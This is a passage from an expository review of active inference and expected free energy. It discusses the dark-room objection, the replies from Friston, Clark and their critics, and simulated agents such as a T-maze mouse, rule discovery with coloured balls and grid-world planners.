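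We can see what the epistemic priors do by treating the choice between A and B as an unknown parameter, much as Nuijten and colleagues treat the location of a reward in a maze. The state is then just the agent's location, and the agent prefers all three locations equally. The epistemic priors give the dark a weight of 1, static 0.5 and looking 1.04. The weight for looking is 0.72 for its moderate ambiguity multiplied by exp(0.368), or 1.44, for its information. The agent's G is 1.099 for the dark, 1.056 for looking and 1.792 for static, so looking narrowly wins. Without the epistemic priors all three actions are equally probable, so looking wins only because the model already gives extra weight to informative observations.

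The authors acknowledge that they constructed the priors so that the derivation would yield G, and that the priors do not encode intuitive beliefs held in advance. The priors also depend on the posterior. An ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins, but these can't be specified until the agent knows how observations would change its beliefs, so the algorithm has to search for beliefs and priors that are consistent with each other.

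The same construction works for any score K of a plan. Multiplying a model by exp(−K) makes minimizing the free energy favor plans with low K. Reversing the sign in the exponent of the third prior produces an agent that avoids learning about its parameters, by inference that is just as valid. The proposition therefore shows that an agent committed to variational inference can plan by expected free energy, but not that it must. Millidge and colleagues had already noted a suggestion by Biehl and colleagues that, if the free energy principle doesn't require G, designers could use other drives, such as empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence over what it will observe.

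A follow-up makes the added parts explicit. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, prove that the epistemic priors are equivalent to adding three entropy terms to the free energy at each step:

2 H(o|s,θ) − H(next state | state, action) − H(o|s)

One of the two copies of H(o|s,θ) penalizes ambiguity, and the other combines with H(o|s) to reward novelty. These observation terms add up to 0 for the dark, −0.043 for looking and 0.693 for static, which are the differences in G found above.

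A second theorem shows that these terms are not enough for proper planning, because ordinary inference can lower the free energy by counting on lucky outcomes that no choice of action could bring about. Following earlier work by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, the paper adds a planning correction, H(action | state), which pushes the agent towards a definite policy by penalizing uncertainty in its choices. This correction does not reward information. An agent with the planning correction alone maximizes expected reward, and one with neither kind of correction performs KL control. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* attributes everything specific to active inference to the choice of corrections. The full set did best overall in the paper's grid worlds, which is evidence that the corrections are useful but not that minimizing surprise implies them.

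Curiosity can disappear even with the priors in place. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, extends the priors to an agent that is learning both how its sensors work and what its actions do. He observes that G is not a variational free energy relative to any fixed model, because it contains the agent's changing beliefs. He also finds that novelty is exactly zero under the usual shortcut for such learning, which treats beliefs about parameters as independent of beliefs about states and observations. Under this shortcut, an imagined observation can't change the agent's beliefs about parameters, so the agent can't expect to learn about them from it.

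Waldeck restores the novelty by giving each imagined step its own copy of the agent's current beliefs about the parameters. As a result, planning ignores what the agent would already have learned at the previous step. For the earlier agent with a tally of one for each letter of the static, a second glance adds only 0.137 nats, but with separate copies it counts as 0.193, the same as the first. Planning again after each real observation limits this overcounting.

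The practical benefit of treating planning as a standard inference problem is that standard approximations apply. Nuijten and colleagues use a small maze with five locations and four time steps. A full table of beliefs for it needs 180,256 numbers, and the count grows exponentially with the number of steps. One approximation splits the beliefs up by time step, which makes the growth linear.

### When information pays for itself

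One kind of curiosity does follow from minimizing expected surprise. Suppose that after its first action the agent has to bet on A or B, and that its preferences assign probability 0.9 to winning and 0.1 to losing. If it bets blind, it wins half the time, and its expected surprise is 1.204 nats. If it looks first and bets on the letter it saw, it wins 90% of the time, and its expected surprise is 0.325 nats. Looking reduces expected surprise on the bet by 0.879 nats and adds none at the first step, so an agent that minimizes expected surprise over both steps will look, even without epistemic value.

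This works only if the second action can depend on what the agent saw. The fixed sequence "look, then bet on A" wins half the time, the same as betting without looking. Nuijten and colleagues point out that standard methods in active inference score each fixed sequence separately, and so undervalue actions that help only if the agent adapts afterwards. In such planners, epistemic value partly makes up for this limitation by rewarding actions that gather information, even though the fixed sequence can't use it. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a full account of optimal exploration would have to link several time steps and include learning, which their one-step analysis leaves out.

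This kind of curiosity lasts only as long as the information is useful. Without the bet, an agent that minimizes expected cost is again indifferent between the letters and the static, while one that minimizes G still prefers the letters. None of these derivations shows that this remaining preference follows from minimizing surprise alone.

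## The dark-room objection and the replies to it

For an agent whose only aim is low surprise, going somewhere nothing happens seems easier than learning about the world. In a dark, silent, empty room, every observation is like the last, and the agent soon predicts them all. Animals don't seek out such rooms and stay there, and most people would find a week in one unbearable. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford, who in 1992 compared a cortex that predicts the world perfectly to nirvana. Later writers turned Mumford's observation into an objection.

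Critics raise the dark-room objection against both the free energy principle and predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain's main task is to minimize errors in its predictions. The objection poses two questions. The first is whether these theories explain what animals do, and the second is what a designer has to specify to keep an artificial agent from hiding, which some trained agents have done. A good answer to the designer's question can still leave the one about animals open.

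### Stating the objection

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the debate as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark). The argument at its center is short:

1. Agents act only to minimize surprise.
2. Nowhere is less surprising than a dark room where nothing changes.
3. Agents will therefore go to the nearest dark room and stay there.
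4. Real animals do no such thing.

So at least one of the first two claims is false. Critics reject the first, and most defenders reject the second.

Thornton argues that rejecting the second claim creates a problem. A spectator who expects a football match is surprised to find the players running round the edge of the pitch, but the surprise disappears if the spectator decides that this is an athletics meeting. How surprising a scene is depends on how the agent interprets it, so a theory that explains behavior by surprise must also explain where interpretations come from. If any interpretation is allowed, every behavior can count as reducing surprise, and the theory is true by definition. But if the agent interprets nothing and only tracks how often each sensation occurs, the dark-room objection succeeds.

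In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) divides the dark-room problem into three worries. The most obvious is about the agent's niche, that is, which surroundings it seeks instead of a dark room, and why. The second is whether an agent that minimizes surprise would ever explore, play or seize an unexpected opportunity. The third is whether the theory still has any empirical content once its defenders have dealt with the first two. Sims points out that the worries are connected, because the usual answer about the niche appeals to what the agent already expects, which makes it harder to explain exploration and to show that the theory has empirical content.

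Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020 in *The Dark Room Problem*. They begin by ruling out the reply that hunger would drive anyone from the room, because hunger is easy to predict. As Klein had pointed out, someone lying in the dark could foresee that they would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. The discomfort of hunger doesn't explain why minimizing prediction error should make a person get up and eat unless the theory explains why hunger is an error. Sun and Firestone also doubt that curiosity can solve the problem, since people dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters without obviously improving their predictions.

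### A dark room can be surprising

Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. The dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the sensations, but the free energy principle concerns H(s|m), their average surprise under the agent's model m.

A small example shows the difference between the two. Suppose one creature's model gives "dark" a probability of 0.01, and "light", "food" and "company" 0.33 each. A second creature's model gives "dark" 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Each creature could live in the dark or divide its time evenly among the other three observations. The values are in nats.

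| | Life in the dark | Varied life |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the observations | 0 | 1.10 |
| Average surprise if the creature expects variety | 4.61 | 1.11 |
| Average surprise if the creature expects darkness | 0.03 | 4.61 |

The creature that expects variety does best by leaving the dark, although its observations then have more entropy, while the one that expects darkness does best by staying. Friston gives animals adapted to life in caves as real examples of the second kind. Bruineberg and colleagues similarly allow that a bat might expect to spend long periods in a dark room, though a human wouldn't (*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, 2018).

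Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, conclude that the dark-room problem is only a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. The original argument still has supporters. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote in 2024 that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and hardly ever come out. Lundh answers that surprise exists only relative to a model, and that human models include a preference for light. This reply seems right against Godfrey-Smith's version, because the premise that staying in a dark room reduces surprise is false for any agent whose model makes darkness improbable.

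It is harder to explain why the model should stay that way. Suppose the creature that expects variety learns its probabilities from a tally, which starts at 1 for "dark" and 33 for each of the other three. If it gets shut in the dark, each observation adds one to the tally for "dark". After 33 observations, "dark" is the most probable, and the creature has a reason to stay. Greater initial confidence only delays this. With starting numbers a hundred times larger, the change takes 3,201 observations.

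The reply therefore needs some predictions that experience doesn't revise. Sun and Firestone accept that innate, stubborn predictions would get an agent out of the room, but they ask which predictions could do this. "I won't die of thirst" doesn't specify an action, and although "I drink water when I'm thirsty" does, people revise it when they learn that the water is unsafe, observe a religious fast, or go on hunger strike. Adding these exceptions to the prediction doesn't help much, because nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals. With enough exceptions, the prediction merely describes how people act and no longer explains why.

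Sims looks to the body to explain why some predictions resist revision. If the brain predicts healthy levels of blood sugar and hydration, a room without food or water becomes more surprising by the hour, because the body's signals move away from those levels. This answers the complaint about hunger, provided the predictions don't change. But if they are merely representations in the brain, the brain should update them when they turn out to be wrong. If a process such as metabolism keeps them fixed, we still need an explanation of how metabolism enters into the brain's computations.

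Sims thinks the free energy principle helps here, because it treats bodily processes as inference too. Sims's example is the daily clock of cyanobacteria, which separates photosynthesis by day from nitrogen fixation at night, because the two are chemically incompatible. If the bacterium is photosynthesizing when its clock indicates night, phosphate levels rise and alter the protein that regulates the clock, which resets it. The clock's rhythm serves as the prior, and the phosphate serves as the prediction error. The rhythm also continues without external cues, so evidence can shift one part of this prior while another part persists. The reply needs roughly this mixture of flexibility and stubbornness, although a bacterial clock is very different from a person on hunger strike.

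A designer can avoid these difficulties. In the planning models, the preference distribution C(o) is separate from the part of the model that learns, and it stays fixed unless the designer lets it change. Model-relative surprise therefore fully answers the engineering question about the niche, because the designer can give darkness a low preference. But explaining why animals have the preferences they have requires biology that the formula doesn't contain.

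### Choosing the priors afterwards

Thornton illustrates the charge of emptiness with four camera robots at a football ground. All four minimize surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. A patch of pink appears in the corner of the picture.

- One robot bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. It finds pink a little unlikely and moves about to get a sharper view, crashing into a barrier on the way.
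- Another expects pictures made of blobs, so it does nothing.
- A third expects fine texture. It wanders round the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- The last understands football. It recognizes a pink elephant standing on the pitch, and flees.

Each robot reduces its surprise, so watching one of them stay, wander or flee gives no support to the claim that agents reduce surprise.

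Friston answers that evolution, or a robot designer, selects the model with the lowest average free energy for its environment. Clark objects that someone must first choose the task on which to compare the robots and the period over which to average. He adds that many species live in the same wood, each adapted in its own way, and he doesn't see what would make one of them optimal. Friston replies that we could in principle rank the woodland animals by their average surprise, and that each environment has one optimal inhabitant.

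The two creatures in the table above suggest a problem with that ranking. The creature that expects darkness and lives in it has an average surprise of 0.03 nats, compared with 1.11 for the one that expects variety and gets it. If selection simply favored low average surprise, it would favor cave dwellers wherever there were caves. Friston would reply that a creature which keeps its surprise low only briefly, because it soon dies, does worse over the long run. But that reply explains selection by survival rather than by low surprise, and cave animals that survive well should still rank above foxes.

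Friston accepts that part of the account is deliberately tautological. Dark-room agents can exist only if some creature can survive in dark rooms, much as an animal is here because it is fit and counts as fit because it is here. He argues that the free energy principle goes beyond the tautology by explaining how organisms keep surprise low, and in particular why they need perception. Klein replies that hardly anyone has denied that adaptive action requires contact with the world. He also rejects the comparison with fitness, because natural selection needs organisms that exist but vary in how well adapted they are. A change in the environment can make an animal sterile, and so badly adapted, without killing it. Evolution also requires reproduction, which, as far as Klein knows, the free energy principle barely addresses.

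Klein concludes that the principle may escape the dark room only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of real organisms. Sims compares the principle, on this view, to the frictionless plane in physics. Idealized laws are useful, so this need not be a fatal flaw. Sims suggests judging the principle by whether it leads to good hypotheses about particular mechanisms, such as the bacterial clock. Sims also notes that natural selection looks true by definition in its barest form, yet nearly everyone accepts it as an empirical theory. On this defense, the principle could be useful even though it doesn't itself explain why people leave dark rooms.

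Sun and Firestone draw a parallel with the behaviorism of B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behavior. When Noam Chomsky pointed to activities that nobody rewards, such as children imitating the sounds of cars, Skinner replied that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or flexible enough to explain anything. Sun and Firestone worry that "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we won't stay in them" has the same defect, since one could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't keep still.

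How fair this criticism is depends on whether it is aimed at the general principle or a particular model. The earlier agent can sit in the dark, look or watch static, and it samples its actions in proportion to exp(−G). A preference of 0.83 for darkness explains why it would spend 80% of its time in the dark, and a preference of 0.12 explains 10% just as well, so the critics are right that preferences can be chosen to fit either result. But looking and watching static lead to the same letters with the same probabilities, and they differ in G by 0.368 nats whatever the agent prefers. An agent that begins at even odds between A and B must therefore look about 1.4 times as often as it watches static. If it watched static more often than it looked, the model would be wrong.

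A defender could still rescue the model by treating a letter in the static as a different observation from a letter on the sign, with its own preference. The model can therefore fail only if the researcher fixes the observations, beliefs and preferences before seeing what the agent does. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark make a similar point in their reply to Sun and Firestone, arguing that once we specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimizing long-term prediction error. This is a good standard, but it requires evidence of an animal's expectations that doesn't come from the behavior they are supposed to explain.

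Even if the theory fit the behavior, that would not settle how brains produce it. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, notes that the theory is meant to work without desires, drives or reward signals, and that systems driven by error alone can be slow. If the error signal carries little information, the brain needs many rounds of guessing, like a parent offering a toddler one snack after another. Someone facing a lion doesn't have time for that. If the signal carries a lot of information, the brain might as well send the original information. Klein accepts that predictive models succeed in particular cases, such as motor control and early vision, where the trade-off happens to favor them. The criticism matters a great deal for the claim that brains work this way, though engineers can largely ignore it.

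### Optimistic predictions

Sims uses examples from Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw to illustrate another weakness of a model based on what is usual for an agent. Such a model seems to imply that a person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, because wealth would be so unfamiliar, and that a wolf that finds a sudden abundance of deer should eat only its usual amount. Sims suggests that deeper expectations, such as having enough food and other resources, can outweigh more superficial ones about what is normal. These deeper expectations concern what would be good for the agent, even if it has rarely experienced it.

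Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, put this kind of optimism at the center of their reply. For example, the body may keep expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, which drives the search for food. The optimism has limits, since an agent that expects too much is soon disappointed and loses confidence in its later expectations. They cite placebo treatments, where a confident expectation of relief reduces pain by an amount that varies with the confidence.

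They also explain where goals come from. A prediction acts like a goal because of its precision, meaning how confidently it is held against contrary evidence. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or from parents and peers. For a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has more precision than the expectation of being fed, and this is their answer to the puzzle about unrevisable predictions. Precision can also fall, as when a child who expects to excel at mathematics keeps doing badly and eventually revises the expectation, so that something like a goal turns into something like a belief.

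This account improves on a fixed list of innate predictions because it allows priorities to change with learning. It also raises the question of why precision rises in one case and falls in another. Hunger and poor marks both contradict an expectation, but the body's expectation persists through months of famine, while the child stops expecting good marks. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the difference depends on the agent's estimated chance of reaching the outcome, which is also learned. They add that agents prefer situations in which they reduce error faster than expected. A dark room offers no error to reduce, so such agents would find it dull. But an agent that values how fast its error falls is pursuing something different from low error, and could seek out errors for the pleasure of removing them.

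Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by equipping the dark room with a drip of the right nutrients, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. An agent that is optimistic only about its bodily state should be happy to stay in this "Homeostatic Room", but people probably wouldn't be. Defenders can extend the optimism to seeing friends and going on hikes, but Sun and Firestone argue that this reintroduces desires, because an outcome counts as optimistic only if the agent wants it. We can't derive the list of optimistic predictions from evolution either, since an ascetic's might include a day of solitary meditation.

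They also describe predictions that people hope will turn out wrong. For example, someone who expects to drink too much on an evening out asks friends to keep watch. If predictions drive action, this expectation should lead the person to drink more, and the friends, who now share it, should encourage the drinking.

The planning models handle this case easily. Suppose the person forecasts a 70% chance of drinking too much without help and a 20% chance with it, while their preferences assign drinking too much a probability of 10%. The risk is 1.03 nats without help and 0.04 with it, so the person asks for help. Like the earlier objection about reaching for a mug, this one is mainly a problem for a theory with only one kind of prediction.

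The 2025 forum post *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want To Get* restates the optimism reply in terms of the agent's present action. An agent can't change what it sees at this instant, only what it does. Suppose there is a dark room on the left and a closed room with unknown but good food on the right. The food room will bring more surprise once the agent is inside, but according to the post, the agent picks the action that is least surprising now. It expects to go where the food is, so turning right is less surprising than turning left.

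This is a sound description of planning as inference, where the agent assumes a good outcome and works out which actions would lead to it. It also shows that a future room's unpredictability needn't count against entering it. But turning right is probable only because the agent prefers food to darkness, as the post says, and it would turn left if it preferred darkness. The restatement clarifies how preferences guide action but doesn't explain how a brain that minimizes surprise comes to have them.

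### Leaving the room to learn

Sims separates why an agent avoids the dark room from why it explores. A creature could dislike darkness and still do the same few things every day. Schwartenbeck and colleagues account for some variety by pointing out that an agent with only slight preferences between outcomes will visit several of them. Such an agent is less repetitive, but it has no reason to explore new places rather than divide its time between familiar ones.

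Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, offer a more direct answer. An agent that minimizes prediction error over a long period must reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if this means more error at first. In their formulation, the agent minimizes expected free energy (G). They say the reward for information arises naturally from the mathematics, but *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which three of the four researchers also worked on, traces it to the way G is defined. If we accept the formula, the reply gives a clear but not always sufficient reason to leave the dark.

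We can see this by making the earlier agent fonder of darkness. Let c be its preference for "dark", and let it split the remaining 1 − c equally between the letters "a" and "b". Then

G(dark) = −ln c

G(look) = −ln((1 − c)/2) − 0.368

Staying in the dark has the lower score when c/(1 − c) is greater than exp(0.368)/2, or 0.72, which means c is greater than about 0.42. The agent's best action is then to stay in the dark, because looking yields only 0.368 nats. An agent that samples its actions will still look sometimes, but rarely if its choices are precise. With c at 0.5 and a precision of 10, it stays in the dark 96% of the time.

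A perfect sensor would raise the threshold only to 0.50, and adding hidden states doesn't raise it further. Suppose there were a thousand equally likely hidden states, each with its own symbol, and a perfect sensor. Looking would then yield ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information. But if the agent spreads its remaining preference over the thousand symbols, the lower preference for each symbol exactly cancels this gain, so the agent still stays in the dark whenever c is above 0.50.

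Even an agent below the threshold may soon return to the dark. With c at 0.4, the agent starts by looking. After it has seen one letter, a second look would bring only 0.146 nats. This raises the score for looking to 1.058, above the 0.916 for the dark, so the agent goes back.

Seth and colleagues have extended plans in mind, but planning further ahead wouldn't change the result in this example. No look can yield more than 0.368 nats, the value at even odds, and above the threshold the preference lost with each look is greater than that, so adding more steps to the plan only adds more losses.

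Longer plans do help when the agent can use what it learns. In the earlier bet on A or B, looking first reduced expected surprise by 0.879 nats, which would outweigh a fairly strong preference for darkness. But this kind of curiosity can't replace preferences, because the agent has to need the information for something it prefers. An agent that prefers darkness may explore to find out which of two switches keeps the lights off, and then stop exploring.

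Sun and Firestone complain that Seth and colleagues don't say how far ahead agents look, whether a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. This horizon can determine whether an agent leaves the dark room. Suppose leaving adds 0.693 nats to the agent's expected free energy at the first step, and what it learns removes 0.1 nats at every later step. If we ignore epistemic value, an agent that considers five later steps will stay and one that considers ten will go. A researcher who can choose the horizon after seeing the behavior can therefore explain either outcome, as can one who is free to choose the priors.

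Sun and Firestone also list activities that seem to teach a person nothing useful. People replay a favorite song and reread a poem they know by heart. Someone with a terminal illness may finally take an exciting trip, with little time left to benefit from better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, for example of eye movements, and not as a hypothesis to test in its own right. Sun and Firestone reply that we can still ask which mental phenomena the framework helps explain. The claim that it covers all of them could turn out to be false, and they think art, adventure and moral concern are more central to that claim than eye movements.

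The song and the poem count against the idea that people leave dark rooms only to improve their predictions. They are still compatible with expected free energy, because a modeler can assign a high preference to a favorite song. But then the explanation rests on preferences again rather than information, which raises the worry that the preferences were chosen afterwards to fit the behavior. Designers who include an information term still need to check the preferences.

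### Models for acting

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) studied the dark room with a simulated agent. They concluded that the paradox mainly reflects an assumption inherited from traditional theories of cognition, that an agent needs an accurate model of the world. If accuracy is the goal, a world with nothing in it is the easiest to model.

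Their alternative is a model that describes how sensing and moving go together. In *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019), they argue that such a model can be a crude approximation of the world, or even a simple link between sensation and movement. They had built an agent with this kind of model in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) (phototaxis is movement in response to light). The agent minimized its free energy by satisfying the relations built into its model, without representing a goal. They proposed judging such a model by whether it lets the agent do its task rather than by how well it predicts sensations.

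This is an alternative to treating the brain as a scientist who wants a perfect theory. It also gives an agent less reason to settle in a dark room, because the agent can have a prediction error about its own movement even where nothing else changes. Whether it does depends on how its expected movement is linked to what it senses. Suppose a two-wheeled robot expects each wheel to turn faster when more light falls on the opposite side. In daylight it drives towards a lamp, but in complete darkness it expects both wheels to be still, so it sits there with no error. If it instead expects both wheels to turn quickly in the dark, and each to slow down as the light on its own side increases, sitting still in the dark produces a large error. The robot then drives until it finds a light and stops beside it.

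Neither robot has an accurate model of its surroundings, yet one stays in the dark room and the other leaves, so the demand for accuracy can't be the only cause of the problem. As a claim about animals, Baltieri and Buckley's proposal depends on evidence that nervous systems link sensing to movement in this way. For someone building a robot, the proposal replaces a list of preferred observations with a choice of how sensing should relate to movement, and the wrong choice can still keep the robot in the dark room.

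## Simulated agents and human choices

Expected free energy is hard to test on someone replaying a favorite song, because we don't know in advance what that person expects or prefers. In a simulation, the designer sets both, so researchers can remove the reward for information, run the agent again and see what changes. With people, they can test whether a model that includes this reward predicts choices better than one without it.

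### A mouse, a cue and some cheese

A common demonstration uses a T-shaped maze from 2015 work by Friston and collaborators. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to compare three agents. A simulated mouse starts at the center. The cheese is in the left or right arm with equal probability, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse can move twice but can't leave the left or right arm once it enters. The correct arm delivers cheese 98% of the time. The mouse's log preferences, before normalization, are 6 for finding cheese, −6 for choosing the wrong arm and 0 for everything else.

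The three agents behaved differently over 50 trials:

- The agent that minimized expected free energy (G) always went to the cue first and then to the arm it indicated.
- The agent that maximized information gain went to the cue, then stayed there or returned to the center. It had nothing left to learn, so it ignored the cheese.
- The agent that maximized expected utility was equally likely to visit the cue or wait at the center. If it visited the cue, it went on to the correct arm. If it waited, it had no way to tell the arms apart.

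The utility agent is indifferent because it scores fixed sequences of moves, as in the earlier bet on A or B. Every sequence has an expected utility of zero, with or without the cue. The active inference agent scores sequences in the same way but adds the expected information. This is 0.693 nats for the cue and 0.595 for one visit to an arm, which is enough to break the tie. Once the agent has seen the cue, it plans again, and the correct arm now has an expected utility of 5.76. By the same arithmetic, the utility agent should be as willing to run straight to an arm as to wait, but in the simulation it never went straight to one. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to its uncertainty about the hidden state.

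*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) objects that a utility maximizer would also seek the cue if it treated its options as two lotteries. In this maze, the expected utility is 0 for gambling on an arm and 5.76 for reading the cue before choosing. An agent that cares only about cheese should therefore read the cue, provided it can plan to act on what it sees. The paper also gives a decision problem where maximizing expected utility may work better than active inference. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that the standard form of G also scores only fixed sequences of actions.

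So the maze doesn't show that utility-seeking agents ignore useful cues. To separate the two objectives, we would need a useless cue, such as one that shows whether a lamp in another building is on. Only an active inference agent whose model included the lamp would give up anything to find out.

### Discovering a rule by experiment

The agent in the 2025 paper on artificial reasoning by Friston and colleagues is more like a scientist, because it has to choose its own tests to discover a rule. On each trial there are three balls, and each is red, green or blue at random. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It can also name a color, and it then finds out whether that color was correct. The center ball determines the answer:

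- If the center ball is green, the answer is green.
- If it is red, the answer is the color of the left ball.
- If it is blue, the answer is the color of the right ball.

The agent has five moves per trial, after which the colors change.

The agent already knows how looking and naming work, but not how the balls determine the answer. It starts by averaging over 81 candidate rules, a few of which are equivalent. In each rule, the color of one particular ball determines which ball has the correct color. The agent tallies the feedback it gets for each combination of colors and answers, and uses the tallies to compare the rules. It adopts the best rule once the log odds in its favor pass 16 nats.

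The agent's log preferences are 0 for no feedback, 2 for "correct" and −6 for "incorrect", which normalize to probabilities of 12%, 88% and 0.03%. These preferences apply only once the agent has adopted a rule. Until then, it has no preference between outcomes and chooses its moves only to gain information.

In one run that the paper describes in detail, the agent began by naming a color on almost every move, since it valued the feedback "incorrect" as much as "correct". It adopted the true rule on trial 18 and made no mistakes afterwards. It would look at the center ball, then at the left or right ball if necessary, and name the color. Over 64 runs, the agent most often found the rule after about 14 trials. Its fastest runs took nine trials, and some took more than 40.

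Friston and colleagues repeated the runs with the same sequences of balls but removed some of the information terms from G. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

| Information the agent values | Mean discovery time | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Current state, parameters and models | 19.4 trials | 150 |
| Current state only | 28.5 trials | 89.2 |
| None | About half the runs failed | 51 |

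The agent with all three terms found the rule sooner in all but five runs. The averages depend partly on the researchers' choice to record a discovery time of 64 trials for any run in which the agent failed to find the rule.

The paper's main innovation is the term for information about models, but these averages don't isolate its effect, because the researchers removed the parameter term at the same time. The only test that separates the two terms is a single run. Without the model term, two rules were still plausible after 32 trials. When the researchers also removed the parameter term, two rules were equally plausible at the end, and the agent had come close to adopting a wrong one at trial 15. This fits their suggestion that information about parameters eliminates most of the bad rules and information about models helps the agent decide between the last few. We would need averages over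 many runs to know how much each contributes.

The agent with no information terms is also a weak baseline. It has no preferences before it adopts a rule, so without the information terms it chooses at random. The score of 51 therefore shows that choosing tests for their information is much better than choosing them at random, but not how well an agent that planned ahead for correct answers would do.

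### Four choices that made the experiments work

Keeping the preferences off at first matters because, if they applied from the start and the agent scored one move at a time, it might never learn the rule. At first, each ball is equally likely to have the correct color. If the three balls have different colors, a guess is right one time in three, and its pragmatic value is 3.33 nats lower than that of giving no answer. The feedback can carry at most 0.64 nats of information, so the agent does better to stay silent. Even if two balls match and the agent names their color, the guess is right only two times in three, and its total value, including the information gained, is still slightly lower than that of silence. But feedback is the agent's only evidence about the rule, so it could get stuck in something like a dark room, avoiding mistakes by never making the guesses it needs to learn from.

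The second choice was to score information about models only one move ahead. Because the colors are random, looking at a ball reveals nothing about the rule until the agent names a color and gets feedback. The one-step model term doesn't include this later benefit, so the agent looks at the balls only because G also rewards information about the current state. This probably explains why Friston and colleagues found that the information terms work better together than separately. In this task, curiosity about the balls happens to prepare the agent to test the rule, but curiosity might not help an agent with many irrelevant things to look at.

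The researchers also supplied the hypotheses. There are 432 combinations of ball colors, gaze positions and answers, so if each could independently be correct or incorrect, there would be 2^432 possible rules. The researchers cut these to 81 by assuming certain symmetries, such as that the answer always matches the color of one of the balls. If all the rules were equally likely, these assumptions would reduce the uncertainty from 299 nats to 4.4, and the agent would have to resolve only the remainder by experiment. The researchers have a procedure for generating such rules automatically, but it requires a model that already describes the game correctly. They acknowledge that this covers only a small part of ARC-AGI-3, the challenge that inspired the work, which requires agents to discover rules without prior information.

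Finally, the designer can suppress the agent's curiosity by multiplying the adopted rule's tallies by 512, which cuts the novelty of another observation to about 0.001 nats. This stops the agent from testing a rule it has good reason to believe. But if the rule is wrong, the agent may need hundreds of contrary observations to outweigh the inflated tallies.

In one of the 64 runs, the agent adopted a wrong rule at trial six. Friston and colleagues suggest using the task to study a similar tendency to jump to conclusions in people with schizophrenia. If inference were exact and the true rule were among the candidates, a false rule would almost never reach the threshold of 16 nats. One error in 64 runs is far more than that, so the agent's approximate tallies probably overstate the evidence. An experimenter relying on a system like this should check how often its near-certain conclusions are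 wrong.

### Grid worlds with parts of the formula removed

Nuijten and colleagues tested more of the formula's parts separately by comparing five planners over 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds, whose layouts the agent doesn't fully know. Their entropy corrections, described earlier, turn ordinary inference into planning by expected free energy.

In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes that its sensors detect poorly from a distance. It can use a step to switch on a scanner, which makes all its later readings nearly perfect. In RockSample, three rocks may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock from a distance, collect it for a reward or penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent searches for gold among hidden dangers, and a scan makes its readings more accurate for only one step.

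| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and risk corrections | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier active inference method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The differences depend on how information helps in each world. Scanning in Frozen Lake makes later observations less noisy, so a planner that only avoids ambiguity has a reason to scan. The earlier method does so and matches the full one. A check in RockSample leaves later observations as noisy as before, so it is useful only for what it reveals about a rock. Only the planner with the novelty term checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. The other four went straight to the exit. This is good evidence that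 the ambiguity and novelty terms serve different purposes, and that an agent can need both.

The comparison isn't evidence that a planner has to value information for its own sake to do well in RockSample. All of these agents hold their beliefs about the layout fixed while planning, so they can't anticipate that a bad reading would lead them to skip a rock. Without the novelty term, they therefore treat a check as a wasted move. RockSample comes from research on planners that maximize reward while allowing for what they may learn. Such a planner would check a rock whenever the reading was worth the delay, but the comparison doesn't include one. Planning this way can take a great deal of computation, so a novelty term may still be a practical substitute.

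The ambiguity term also affects agents that know their surroundings well. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, describe a grid with five rooms, one with noisy observations. Their agent prefers to reach the goal by a longer route that avoids the noisy room. This is sensible if getting lost has serious consequences, but otherwise the agent takes extra steps to get clear observations it may not need.

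### Choosing data for a clinical trial

Proponents of active inference have also used expected free energy to decide which data to collect. In one simulation, an algorithm estimates an unknown curve by choosing where to measure it. Random measurements often fall close together, while maximizing expected information gain spreads them out. With a small preference of 0.25 nats for stopping, the algorithm stops after 15 measurements instead of taking all 28. The information term is especially useful if some parts of the curve are noisier than others, for the same reason that it kept the earlier agent from preferring static.

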